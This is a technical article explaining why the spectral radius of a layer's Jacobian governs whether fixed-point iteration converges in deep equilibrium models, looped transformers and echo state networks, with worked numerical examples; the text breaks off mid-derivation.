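# Spectral radius as a stability condition for fixed-point iteration in deep equilibrium models and other implicit networks

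## Implicit networks and the forward iteration

An implicit network is a neural network whose output is the solution of an equation. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and takes its answer from the last one. An implicit network has one layer f, and its output for an input x is a state z* that the layer leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

Such a state is a fixed point of the layer. The simplest way to look for one is forward iteration, which starts from some state, usually zero, and applies the layer repeatedly until the state stops changing. Sometimes the state never stops changing. Near a fixed point, convergence depends on the spectral radius of the layer's matrix of derivatives, which should be below 1. In a randomly initialised network, the spectral radius tends to grow with the size of the weights, so forward iteration stops working beyond a certain weight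 scale, which can be calculated for simple networks.

A single linear unit already shows most of the trouble. Let f(z, x) = wz + x, with one weight w. (Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Gradient flow for deep equilibrium single-index models*, study the training of nearly this model.) The equation z = wz + x rearranges to z* = x/(1 − w), which is a valid answer for every w except 1. With x = 1 and a start at zero, forward iteration gives:

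| w | Fixed point | Iterates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … |
| −0.5 | 0.667 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 1 | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … |

Subtracting z* = wz* + x from the update z_{t+1} = wz_t + x gives z_{t+1} − z* = w(z_t − z*), so each step multiplies the error by w. With w = 2 and x = 1, the equation has the solution z* = −1, but each step doubles the distance to it.

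### The deep equilibrium model

In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun applied this idea to large language models and called the result a deep equilibrium model, or DEQ. They had noticed that when a network applies the same layer repeatedly, its state changes less and less, so they proposed solving for the end point directly. The layer f can be of almost any type. They used a convolutional layer and a transformer layer, the latter being the kind used in current language models. The weights are tied, meaning that every iteration uses the same matrices, and each iteration also receives the input x again.

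Bai and colleagues show that a weight-tied network can reproduce any ordinary L-layer network of the same depth. They stack the states of all L layers into one long vector and build one large matrix that moves the signal from each block to the next. This widens the state by a factor that grows linearly with L.

Feeding in x at every step, however, is nearly essential. If x were only the starting state of the one-unit example, with z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t afterwards, the iteration would converge to zero for every input. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves more generally that for smooth networks without repeated input, and for almost all parameter values, the fixed points form a countable set that does not depend on x, so x can at most determine which one the iteration reaches.

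DEQs are appealing because they can be trained with less memory. Backpropagation through an ordinary network needs the intermediate values of every layer, so training memory grows with depth. A DEQ can instead be trained by differentiating the fixed-point equation. For the single unit, differentiating z* = wz* + x with respect to w gives dz*/dw = z* + w·dz*/dw, so dz*/dw = z*/(1 − w), which is 4 when w = 0.5 and x = 1. The formula uses only the final state, so the earlier iterates need not be stored. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, state the general case. K iterations of a map with L layers are equivalent to a tied network of depth K × L, and backpropagation through them takes memory proportional to K, while implicit differentiation takes a constant amount.

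The memory saving is large in practice. Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer convolutional network with its DEQ counterpart on WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million words. Both models had 180 million parameters and reached nearly the same test perplexity (29.2 for the convolutional network and 29.0 for the DEQ, where lower is better), but the convolutional network needed 24.7 GB of memory and the DEQ 3.3 GB. Gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them, reduced the convolutional network's memory use only to 5.2 GB.

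However, a fixed point must exist and a solver must find it. The DEQ in that comparison took 2.4 times as long to train as the stack and 1.64 times as long to run, and these ratios assume a fairly loose stopping rule. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) states that DEQs need vastly more computing time than conventional methods and attributes this to repeated iterations that are not guaranteed to converge for any given input. Forward iteration is only one way to solve the equation. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, a root-finder that corrects each step with an estimate of the derivatives.

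Other networks also iterate a layer. According to *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026), the original graph neural network of 2009 defined each node's state by a fixed-point equation, and the network in *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) iterates to equilibrium so that information can cross a graph of any size. An echo state network drives a fixed random recurrent layer with a sequence of inputs and trains only the readout. A looped transformer runs the same stack of transformer blocks several times. Of the four looped transformers examined in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), three settle to fixed points and the fourth, Ouro, keeps drifting. Looped transformers differ from DEQs mainly in training, which usually backpropagates through only the last few iterations, as Pethick (2026) explains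 in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*.

### Eigenvalues, norms and the Jacobian

With more than one unit, a matrix replaces the weight w, and there is no longer a single measure of its size. The matrix A with rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.3) sends a vector (a, b) to (0.8a + b, 0.3b). It changes the direction of most vectors. For example, it sends (0, 1) to (1, 0.3). But it sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0), which is 0.8 times the original, and (2, −1) to (0.6, −0.3), which is 0.3 times the original. Vectors that a matrix only scales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors, here 0.8 and 0.3, are its eigenvalues.

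The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, so ρ(A) = 0.8. The absolute value matters because eigenvalues can be negative or complex. A negative eigenvalue flips its eigenvector at every step. A complex pair represents a rotation combined with a scaling, and the absolute value gives the scaling. For example, a quarter turn of the plane preserves no real direction, and its eigenvalues are i and −i, both of absolute value 1. Most eigenvalues of a large matrix with independent Gaussian entries are complex.

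The operator norm, by contrast, measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector in a single step. A sends the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (1.28, 0.24), which has length 1.30, and it stretches no other unit vector noticeably more. So the operator norm of A (its top singular value) is about 1.30, although its spectral radius is only 0.8. The spectral radius can never exceed the operator norm, because A stretches an eigenvector by exactly the absolute value of its eigenvalue, and the operator norm is by definition the largest stretch there is. *Efficient and Effective Implicit Dynamic Graph Neural Network* (2024) contains this proof.

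The two numbers differ because the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (2, −1) are not orthogonal. A matrix without a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors is called non-normal, and applying it repeatedly can lengthen a vector for a few steps before shrinking it.

Layers used in practice are nonlinear, but a smooth layer is approximately linear near any given state. Its Jacobian J at that state is the matrix of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j gives how fast output i changes with state coordinate j. The Jacobian of f(z, x) = Az + x is A everywhere, while that of a nonlinear layer varies from state to state. If the Jacobian at the fixed point has spectral radius below 1, the fixed point is locally stable, which means that the iteration converges to it from any state close enough.

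El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, write an ordinary feedforward network as an implicit network whose matrix has nonzero blocks only on one side of the diagonal. All the eigenvalues of such a matrix are zero, so its spectral radius is zero, the smallest possible value. Forward iteration reaches the exact answer after as many steps as there are layers.

In practice, convergence is judged by the residual, the distance between successive iterates. The residual goes to zero when the iteration converges, but a small residual does not guarantee that the state is close to the fixed point. In the one-unit example with w = 0.99, each step covers a hundredth of the remaining distance, so when the residual is 0.1, the state is still about 10 away from the fixed point.

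In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran a public looped model for Sudoku that stops when its relative residual drops below 0.1. The model solved 89% of 1,000 puzzles, but none of its final states had a relative residual below 0.001. Evidently a model can give good answers without reaching a fixed point, and the threshold served only as a stopping rule.

### Existence, uniqueness and reach

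Whether a fixed point exists, whether it is unique, and whether forward iteration converges to it are separate questions. A single unit with the ReLU activation, z = max(0, az + b), is enough to show this.

- With a = 2 and b = 1 there is no solution. Zero fails, because the right-hand side is then 1, and the only candidate on the sloping part is −1, which a ReLU cannot output.
- With a = 2 and b = −1 there are two, 0 and 1. Iteration from 0.9 runs 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and stays there; from 1.1 it runs 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and off to infinity. Nothing that starts near 1, short of 1 itself, ends there.
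- With a = −2 and b = 1 there is exactly one solution, 1/3. Forward iteration from zero gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

El Ghaoui and colleagues call a weight matrix well-posed for an activation function if the equation has exactly one solution for every constant b. They show that a ReLU unit with negative a is always well-posed. This includes the unit with a = −2, but forward iteration still fails on it. Another solver could easily find the solution, 1/3.

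If a map is a contraction, meaning that each step brings every pair of states closer by at least a fixed factor, Banach's theorem guarantees a single fixed point and convergence to it from any start. Most networks are not built to satisfy this strict condition. For those, Daulbaev and colleagues point to a weaker result, Brouwer's theorem: a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself has at least one fixed point. A layer that ends in tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, maps a box into itself and so always has a fixed point, however large its weights.

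Brouwer's theorem requires the set to be convex as well as bounded. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) notes that rotating a circle, which is not convex, moves every point on it. The theorem also does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or that iteration converges to it. For example, z = tanh(2z) has three solutions, 0 and roughly ±0.96, and iteration started near 0 but not at it converges to one of the other two.

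### What divergence looks like

In what follows, divergence means that the residual does not go to zero. In a linear or ReLU network, the iterates can grow without bound. The linear unit with w = 2, for example, doubles its error at each step until the computation overflows. The iterates of a tanh network stay bounded, but they can still fail to converge. The only fixed point of z = tanh(−2z) is 0, but iterating from 0.1 gives −0.20, 0.38, −0.64, 0.85, −0.94, and the iterates end up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. With many units, the state can also wander irregularly within its bounds.

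A state can appear to have converged when it is still changing. Agarwala and Schoenholz (2022), in *Deep equilibrium networks are sensitive to initialization statistics*, point out that the average squared size of the state may converge even when no stable fixed point exists, so a plot of its length looks flat while every coordinate keeps changing. The state's direction can also be misleading. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised looped transformers without repeated input, and in one common design the state grew without bound. Its direction hardly changed because each new contribution was small relative to the accumulated total, so a measure that compares only directions indicated convergence. In both cases, the residual is a safer measure of convergence.

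Trained models show the milder form. Bai and colleagues found that after 12 epochs of training, a stacked weight-tied transformer tended to oscillate around a fixed point that Broyden's method located without trouble.

### A network of width 1,000

Agarwala and Schoenholz work with about the simplest nonlinear DEQ there is, z = φ(Wz) + x. Here W is an N × N weight matrix and φ acts on each coordinate separately. It is either tanh or hard-tanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 alone and clips everything else to the nearer end. Multiplying both sides by W and writing h for Wz gives a form that is easier to analyse:

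h = Wφ(h) + Wx

The forward iteration is h_{t+1} = Wφ(h_t) + Wx. Since φ is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point h* however large W is, but the iteration can fail to converge.

The entries of W are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance V/N. Dividing by N keeps the total effect of a row steady as the network widens. V is approximately the average squared singular value of W, and exactly so in the limit of large N. The weight scale √V is roughly the factor by which W changes the length of a typical vector. The coordinates of x are independent with mean zero and variance one. With N = 1,000 and √V = 1, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.032, and x has a length of about 32. Starting from h = 0, the first step gives Wx, whose coordinates have variance V.

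The weights are tied, so every iteration uses the same matrix W. Much of the theory is easier for untied weights, where each iteration draws a new random matrix. The untied iteration has no fixed point, but the distribution of its coordinates converges, and Agarwala and Schoenholz use it as a comparison throughout their paper.

For this model, the Jacobian at the fixed point has entries W_ij φ′(h*_j), so it is W with each column multiplied by the slope of φ at the corresponding coordinate. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, 0.42 at one and 0.07 at two, while that of hard-tanh is 1 inside the clipping range and 0 outside. Larger weights enlarge W, but they also push coordinates of h* out to where φ is flat, which shrinks the Jacobian's columns. The critical weight scale is the value of √V at which the growth in W outweighs this shrinkage and forward iteration is predicted to stop converging.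 In simulations at this width with hard-tanh, the residual after many steps is practically zero for small √V and clearly positive for large √V.

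## Why the largest eigenvalue decides convergence

Without its activation function, the network of width 1,000 becomes linear, z = Wz + x, and for a linear network the convergence condition has a short and complete proof. Let e_t = z_t − z* be the error after t steps. As with the single unit, each step multiplies the error by the weights, so e_{t+1} = We_t, and therefore

e_t = W^t e_0

The input has dropped out. The iteration converges from every start exactly when high powers of W shrink every vector to zero.

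Suppose W has a full set of eigenvectors v_1, …, v_N with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_N. The initial error can be written as c_1v_1 + … + c_Nv_N, and after t steps it is c_1λ_1^t v_1 + … + c_Nλ_N^t v_N. If ρ(W) < 1, every term goes to zero. If some eigenvalue λ with eigenvector v has absolute value 1 or more, an iteration that starts at z* + v has error λ^t v, which does not go to zero. (For a complex λ, the iteration also fails to converge to z* when it starts at z* plus the real part of v.) For matrices without a full set of eigenvectors, Saad (2003), in *Iterative Methods for Sparse Linear Systems*, splits the matrix into Jordan blocks, whose powers contain λ^t multiplied by at most a fixed power of t. When |λ| < 1, λ^t shrinks faster than any power of t grows, so the condition is still ρ(W) < 1.

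The same result follows from adding up the iterates. Starting from zero, forward iteration gives x, then x + Wx, then x + Wx + W²x, so that

z_t = (I + W + W² + … + W^{t−1})x

where I is the identity matrix. Silva (2026), in *SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors*, reads this sum as the direct input plus everything that reaches a unit after one, two or more passes through the connections. Multiplying the bracket by I − W cancels all but two terms and leaves I − W^t. If ρ(W) < 1, then W^t vanishes and the sum converges to (I − W)^(-1), a limit known as the Neumann series. If ρ(W) is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and the series diverges.

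The solution z* = (I − W)^(-1)x exists under a much weaker condition than convergence requires. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that it exists whenever 1 is not an eigenvalue of W, and that a Gaussian random matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 with probability zero. So a random linear network practically always has a fixed point, whether or not forward iteration can find it. For example, let W have 0.5 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with x = (1, 1). The fixed point is (2, 1/3). Starting from 0, the first coordinate converges, like the single unit with w = 0.5, while the second runs 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, 11. In double precision, the second coordinate diverges even if iteration starts at the fixed point, because a computer stores 1/3 with an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which doubles at each step and exceeds 1 after 56 steps.

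### How fast, and in what pattern

The largest eigenvalue also determines how fast the iteration converges, because the other components of the error shrink faster. If an error starts with equal parts along eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, then after ten steps the second part is 0.3% of the first. From then on, each step multiplies the error by about 0.9. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about ln 10 / ln(1/ρ) steps. The textbook chapter *Iterative Methods for Linear Algebraic Systems* derives this formula for the worst starting point.

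| ρ | Steps per decimal digit | Steps for six digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 13,809 |

When the spectral radius ρ is just below 1, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 2.3/(1 − ρ) iterations, so halving the gap between ρ and 1 doubles the number of iterations. A network with ρ only slightly below 1 may therefore be useless in practice if its solver stops after 30 iterations.

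The spectral radius gives the speed of convergence, but the pattern depends on where the leading eigenvalue lies in the complex plane. The state approaches the fixed point from one side if that eigenvalue is positive, and overshoots at every step, landing on alternate sides, if it is negative. With a complex pair, the state spirals toward the fixed point. For example, a pair with absolute value 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees takes the error once around the fixed point in 12 steps and shrinks it to 28% of its original length. A large Gaussian matrix has many complex eigenvalues of nearly the same size, so the error is a mixture of spirals with different periods, and any single coordinate looks irregular.

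The residual z_{t+1} − z_t equals (W − I)e_t, so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, its size is |λ − 1| times the error. With λ = 0.99, the residual is a hundredth of the error, as in the one-unit example with w = 0.99. With λ = −0.99, it is 1.99 times the error. The two iterations converge equally fast, but if both stop at the same residual threshold, the error allowed in the first is about 200 times larger.

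### Linearising the nonlinear network

With the activation function back in place, the iteration is h_{t+1} = Wφ(h_t) + Wx. Let δ_t = h_t − h* be a small error. In each coordinate, φ(h* + δ) is approximately φ(h*) + φ′(h*)δ, and subtracting the fixed-point equation leaves

δ_{t+1} ≈ W diag(φ′(h*)) δ_t

with a remainder of order δ². Here diag(φ′(h*)) is the diagonal matrix of slopes. Close to the fixed point, the nonlinear network therefore behaves like a linear one whose weight matrix is the Jacobian J = W diag(φ′(h*)). The form z = φ(Wz) + x has the Jacobian diag(φ′(h*))W instead, but the two products have the same eigenvalues, so ρ does not depend on which form one iterates.

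The input does not appear explicitly in this equation, but it still affects convergence because it helps determine h* and hence the slopes. The single tanh unit with weight −2, whose iterates end up alternating when x = 0, has its fixed point at h* = 0 for that input, with a Jacobian of −2. With x = 2, the fixed point moves to about −2.06, where the slope is only 0.06. The Jacobian becomes −0.12, and each step adds nearly one decimal digit of accuracy. With the same weights, the iteration can therefore converge for some inputs and not for others.

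It is tempting to conclude that the activation function can only help, since the slopes of tanh and hard-tanh never exceed 1. For a symmetric W this is true: the slopes cannot raise the spectral radius. In general it is false. Take two hard-tanh units with the weight matrix W = [[2, −1], [4, −2]], written row by row, and the input x = (0.1, 0). Both eigenvalues of W are 0, so ρ(W) = 0. The network has three fixed points:

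| Fixed point h* | Slopes | ρ(J) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 1.6) | 1, 0 | 2 |
| (1.2, 2.4) | 0, 0 | 0 |

At the middle fixed point, the second unit is clipped. This removes the second column of W, whose negative entries had been cancelling the effect of the first, and leaves [[2, 0], [4, 0]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. From (0.79, 1.58), the first coordinate goes to 0.78, 0.76, 0.72, 0.64, 0.48 and eventually settles at 0.2. From (0.81, 1.62), it climbs and settles at 1.2. So the spectral radius of W alone does not determine whether a fixed point is stable, even when it is zero.

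With hard-tanh, each unit clipped at the fixed point contributes a column of zeros to J, so the nonzero eigenvalues of J are those of the block of W that connects the unclipped units to one another. If 300 of 1,000 units are clipped, stability depends on a 700 × 700 block.

The Jacobian must also be that of the map the solver applies. Silva's damped solver moves the state only a fraction α of the way to the layer's output at each step, so the matrix to check is (1 − α)I + αJ instead of the layer's Jacobian J.

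### The local theorem and its limits

Ostrowski's theorem turns the linear approximation into a guarantee. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states it for a map that is differentiable at a fixed point in the interior of its domain, and credits the proof to Ortega and Rheinboldt's 1970 book. If the Jacobian at the fixed point has spectral radius ρ < 1, the fixed point is locally stable. When 0 < ρ < 1, the error is eventually multiplied by about ρ at each step, and *Inverse Iterations for Phase-Invariant Nonlinear Eigenvalue Problems* (2026) adds that no smaller factor holds uniformly for all nearby starting points. When ρ = 0, convergence is faster than geometric, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2013).

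The operator norm of J may exceed 1 even when ρ is below 1, so a step can increase the ordinary length of the error. The proof therefore uses a different norm. The same textbook chapter proves that, for any matrix and any small ε > 0, some norm exists in which the matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of ρ + ε. If ε is small enough that ρ + ε < 1, the linear part of each step shrinks the error in that norm by at least a fixed factor. Near enough to h*, the remainder of order δ² is too small to undo this, so the nonlinear map is a contraction on a small region around the fixed point.

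The theorem does not give the size of that region. The scalar map z → 0.9z + z² has a fixed point at 0 with slope 0.9 and another at 0.1 with slope 1.1. Positive starts below 0.1 converge to 0, and starts above 0.1 diverge to infinity. The quoted rate also applies only near the end of the iteration. Starting from 0.09, this map takes about 45 steps to reduce the error by a factor of ten, twice the 22 steps calculated from the slope, because the iterates move slowly near 0.1. Vu and Raich (2021), in *A Closed-Form Bound on the Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Iterative Methods*, bound the number of steps by the count for the linear approximation plus an overhead for the approximation error, and they prove the bound tight for scalar quadratic maps of this type. Convergence from every start requires conditions on the layer everywhere, not just at the fixed point.

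If ρ > 1, the fixed point is unstable. From some starting points arbitrarily close to it, the iterates move away, and in practice rounding error is enough to cause this. The iterates need not diverge, however. In the hard-tanh example, they left one fixed point and settled at another.

When ρ = 1, the linear part does not determine whether the iteration converges. The maps z → tanh(z) and z → z + z³ both have slope 1 at zero. The first converges to zero, but slowly. Starting from 1, it takes about 150 steps to reach 0.1 and 15,000 to reach 0.01. The second moves away from zero. Agarwala and Schoenholz state their condition as "if and only if" the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, which overlooks this case. The omission is harmless with random weights, because ρ is practically never exactly 1.

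The spectral radius of the Jacobian at states other than the fixed point is a poor guide to convergence. Until the state settles, each step applies a different matrix, and the spectral radius of a product of matrices can exceed the product of their spectral radii. The matrices [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] both have spectral radius 0, but applying them alternately to the vector (1, 0), starting with the second, gives (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), doubling its length at every step. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) uses this effect to build chaotic systems in which small errors grow in the long run even though the Jacobian has ρ < 1 at every step. Ostrowski's theorem avoids this problem because the Jacobian hardly changes from one step to the next near a fixed point.

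### Growth before decay

Even a single, unchanging matrix can enlarge an error considerably before shrinking it. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, illustrates this with the matrix B = [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]]. Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Its powers are

B^t = [[0.9^t, 5t·0.9^(t−1)], [0, 0.9^t]]

The diagonal entries decay from the start, but the upper right entry contains the factor t and rises from 5 at t = 1 to 19.4 at t = 9 and t = 10, so an error of length 1 in the second coordinate becomes an error of length 19 in the first. The largest possible growth factor doesn't fall below 1 until step 55. If B were symmetric with the same spectral radius, every error would have shrunk about 300-fold by then.

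Gelfand's formula reconciles this growth with the spectral radius. For any matrix norm,

ρ(A) = lim ‖A^t‖^(1/t) as t → ∞

The norm ‖A^t‖ is the largest growth over t steps, and its t-th root is the average growth factor per step. For B, with the operator norm, the average starts far above 0.9 and takes a long time to come down:

| Steps t | Largest growth ‖B^t‖ | Average factor per step |
|---|---|---|
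| 1 | 5.16 | 5.157 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 1.345 |
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.007 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.959 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴² | 0.908 |

The formula can also be used to estimate ρ without writing out the Jacobian. Apply the Jacobian to a vector k times, and the kth root of the factor by which the vector's norm grows is the estimate. Buehlmaier estimated ρ this way for small looped transformers, and the results were within 0.008 of those computed directly from the eigenvalues. Using too few steps can give a misleading estimate. Based on the table, the estimate for B would still be above 1 after 50 steps.

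B also illustrates the special norm used in Ostrowski's proof. Measuring the second coordinate in units a hundred times smaller turns the matrix into [[0.9, 0.05], [0, 0.9]], whose operator norm is 0.925. Every step therefore shrinks the error when it is measured in those units, and the 19-fold growth appears only when both coordinates are weighted equally.

Non-normality causes the growth. If J has a full set of eigenvectors and V is the matrix with those eigenvectors as columns, then J^t = VΛ^tV^(-1), where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. After t steps, an error is therefore at most κ·ρ^t times its original size, with κ = ‖V‖·‖V^(-1)‖. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) uses this bound to show how long the growth might last: with κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, an error could stay above its original size for about 700 steps. The paper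 calls ρ < 1 insufficient for decay when J is non-normal. This is true of decay at every step, but ρ < 1 does guarantee that the error eventually decays.

If the eigenvectors are orthogonal and have unit length, κ is 1 and growth is impossible. κ is large when they are nearly parallel, but the bound can then be far higher than the actual growth. For example, changing one diagonal entry of B from 0.9 to 0.8999 gives B two distinct eigenvectors and a κ of about 100,000, but the actual peak is still about 19.

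Trained networks show this effect. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a Continuous Thought Machine, a network that updates an internal state over a series of ticks, trained to classify images. Its Jacobian has ρ of about 0.15, which would normally mean very fast convergence, but its operator norm is roughly 4.5, about 30 times larger. In an untrained copy the ratio is only about 7, so most of the non-normality comes from training. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) tracks the powers of the Jacobian for networks that simulate physical dynamics by feeding their predictions back in. In one network with ρ = 0.83, errors can grow by a factor of 1.58 in the first step, but the largest growth factor is below 1 by the second step. In a variant with ρ = 0.90, that factor stays above 1 through step 6. B produces a much larger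 transient than either network. Buehlmaier's transformers also have an operator norm above 1 and ρ below 1 in most of the settings tested.

In a linear network, a transient only delays convergence. In a nonlinear network, it can also determine whether the iteration converges at all, because an error that first grows 19-fold may leave the region where the linear approximation holds. The iteration then has to start about 19 times closer to the fixed point than the size of that region suggests.

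Non-normality also makes the spectral radius sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Replacing the zero in the lower left of B with 0.002 moves the eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.8 and 1.0, so the iteration no longer converges. For a normal matrix with the same spectral radius, only a change of operator norm at least 0.1 could prevent convergence. The ε-pseudospectrum is the set of all numbers that can become eigenvalues under changes smaller than ε, and both *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* and the paper on training dynamics use it to explain transient growth.

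### The backward pass

Training a DEQ through its fixed-point equation leads to a second fixed-point equation, this time for the gradient. With θ for the weights, the one-unit formula dz*/dw = z*/(1 − w) becomes dz*/dθ = (I − J)^(-1) ∂f/∂θ. Inverting a matrix of this size is expensive. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, describe the usual alternative. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to z*, one first solves

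u = Jᵀu + g

and then multiplies u by the transpose of ∂f/∂θ. The equation for u is a linear network with Jᵀ as its weight matrix and g as its input. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the iteration u_{k+1} = Jᵀu_k + g converges exactly when ρ(J) < 1, and its error shrinks at the same eventual rate as that of forward iteration. The powers of J and Jᵀ also have equal operator norms, so the largest possible transient is the same in both directions.

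When ρ(J) < 1, the backward iteration converges from any starting point because its equation is linear, whereas the forward iteration is guaranteed to converge only from points near the fixed point. However, J must be evaluated at the true fixed point. If the forward solver stops early at some other state, the backward iteration may still converge, but to the wrong gradient.

The backward pass, like the forward pass, can have a solution even when the iteration fails. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) shows that, for a model with a scalar state, the solution exists if the derivative of the layer with respect to its state does not equal 1. The linear unit with w = 2 and x = 1 satisfies this condition. Its fixed point is −1, and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to w is z*/(1 − w) = 1. The backward iteration adds the terms −1, −2, −4, ..., so its partial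 sums are −1, −3, −7, .... These all have the wrong sign, so gradient descent would move the weight in the wrong direction.

Many implementations stop the backward sum after a few terms to save time. Along an eigenvector of Jᵀ, five terms recover 41% of the full sum if the eigenvalue is 0.9, but only 5% if it is 0.99. The truncated gradient is therefore weakest in the directions in which the network converges most slowly. Training can still succeed. In *On Training Implicit Models* (2021), Geng, Zhang and colleagues trained a DEQ with 170,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. A damped five-term sum reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for their best run with the exact gradient. On larger tasks, their truncated gradients made training 1.4 to 1.7 times faster overall. Their analysis assumes that the layer is a contraction, but they note that ρ < 1 at the fixed point would largely suffice.

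## Conditions that guarantee convergence for every input

The local theorem uses the Jacobian at the fixed point, which changes with the input, so a guarantee for every input has to depend on the weights alone. The condition ρ(W) < 1 is not enough, even though it is necessary and sufficient for linear networks and the slopes of tanh and hard-tanh never exceed 1. The earlier hard-tanh network has ρ(W) = 0 but three fixed points. Several stricter conditions do guarantee convergence, and they differ greatly in how large they allow the weights to be.

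In this section the layer has the form z = φ(Wz + b), where b depends on the input and the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1, as for tanh, hard-tanh and ReLU. The network of width 1,000 fits this form, with z − x as its state and b = Wx.

### How saturation defeats a small spectral radius

In a network of two hard-tanh units with W = [[2, −3.75], [1, −2]] and b = (3.75, 5), the eigenvalues of W are 0.5 and −0.5. Since W² = I/4, a linear network with the same weights would shrink every error by a factor of four in two steps.

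Write the state as (p, q). After one step of the hard-tanh network, both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The second unit then receives p − 2q + 5, which is at least 2, so its output is 1 from then on. The first unit receives 2p − 3.75 + 3.75, so its update becomes p → hardtanh(2p), which has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. With q = 1, starting at p = 0.01 gives 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 and then 1, while starting at p = −0.01 leads to −1. The same input can therefore produce different outputs depending on the starting state.

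As in the earlier example with ρ(W) = 0, clipping the second unit removes a connection that had been cancelling the first unit's growth (here, the −3.75).

The proof of the local theorem used a special norm in which the Jacobian shrinks every vector. That argument does not extend to this case, because clipping can lengthen vectors in such a norm. W halves every length in the norm that treats its eigenvectors (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) as perpendicular vectors of length 1. But setting the second coordinate of (2.5, 1) to zero gives (2.5, 0), which is 3.5 times as long in that norm.

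### The echo state rule of thumb

Researchers on echo state networks faced this problem long before DEQs existed. Training only the readout makes sense if the network has the echo state property, meaning that the state of its recurrent layer, the reservoir, depends on the inputs so far and not on the initial state. When the input is constant, this property means that forward iteration converges to the same state from every initial state.

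Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, proved two bounds for tanh reservoirs. An operator norm below 1 guarantees the echo state property for all inputs. A spectral radius above 1 rules it out if zero is a permitted input, because the zero state is then an unstable fixed point. There is a wide gap between these bounds, but every standard sigmoid network Jaeger had tried with ρ(W) < 1 had echo states. He therefore recommended ρ(W) < 1 as a heuristic, which others came to treat as a rule.

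Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, show that the rule is neither sufficient nor necessary. Their tanh network with W = [[0, 10], [−0.012, 1.1]] and zero input has ρ(W) = 0.977, yet the zero state, (0.999, 0.438) and its negative each attract nearby starts. The cause is again saturation. The second unit excites itself with weight 1.1, and only the loop through the first unit counteracts this. Once the first unit saturates, the loop can contribute at most 0.012 to the second unit's input. They also give a four-unit network with ρ(W) = 0.955 whose iterates, from arbitrary starts, approach a long cycle instead of a fixed point.

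Iteration can also converge when the spectral radius is above 1. The single unit z = tanh(2z + 1) has a spectral radius of 2, but iteration from any starting point between −1 and 1 converges to about 0.995, where tanh is nearly flat. Yildiz and colleagues report that many applications work best with a spectral radius well above 1, and that scaling it down as a precaution therefore wastes some of the reservoir's capacity.

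The old rule ρ(W) < 1 still has support for large random reservoirs. *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* (2012) uses random matrix theory to show that the update is contractive with high probability even when only ρ(W) < 1 holds. The update cannot contract every pair of states, since the operator norm of a Gaussian matrix with ρ(W) just below 1 is close to 2. But it plausibly contracts typical pairs, because such a matrix multiplies the length of a typical vector by only about ρ(W). *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* reports a similar result from large-scale experiments with zero input and zero bias. So ρ(W) < 1 is a reasonable heuristic for a large random matrix, but neither result covers trained matrices.

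### Comparing two starts

To see what a real guarantee needs, run the iteration from two different states with the same input, and let δ_t be the difference between them after t steps. In each coordinate, φ turns a change in its argument into a change of the same sign and at most the same size. Therefore

δ_{t+1} = D_t W δ_t

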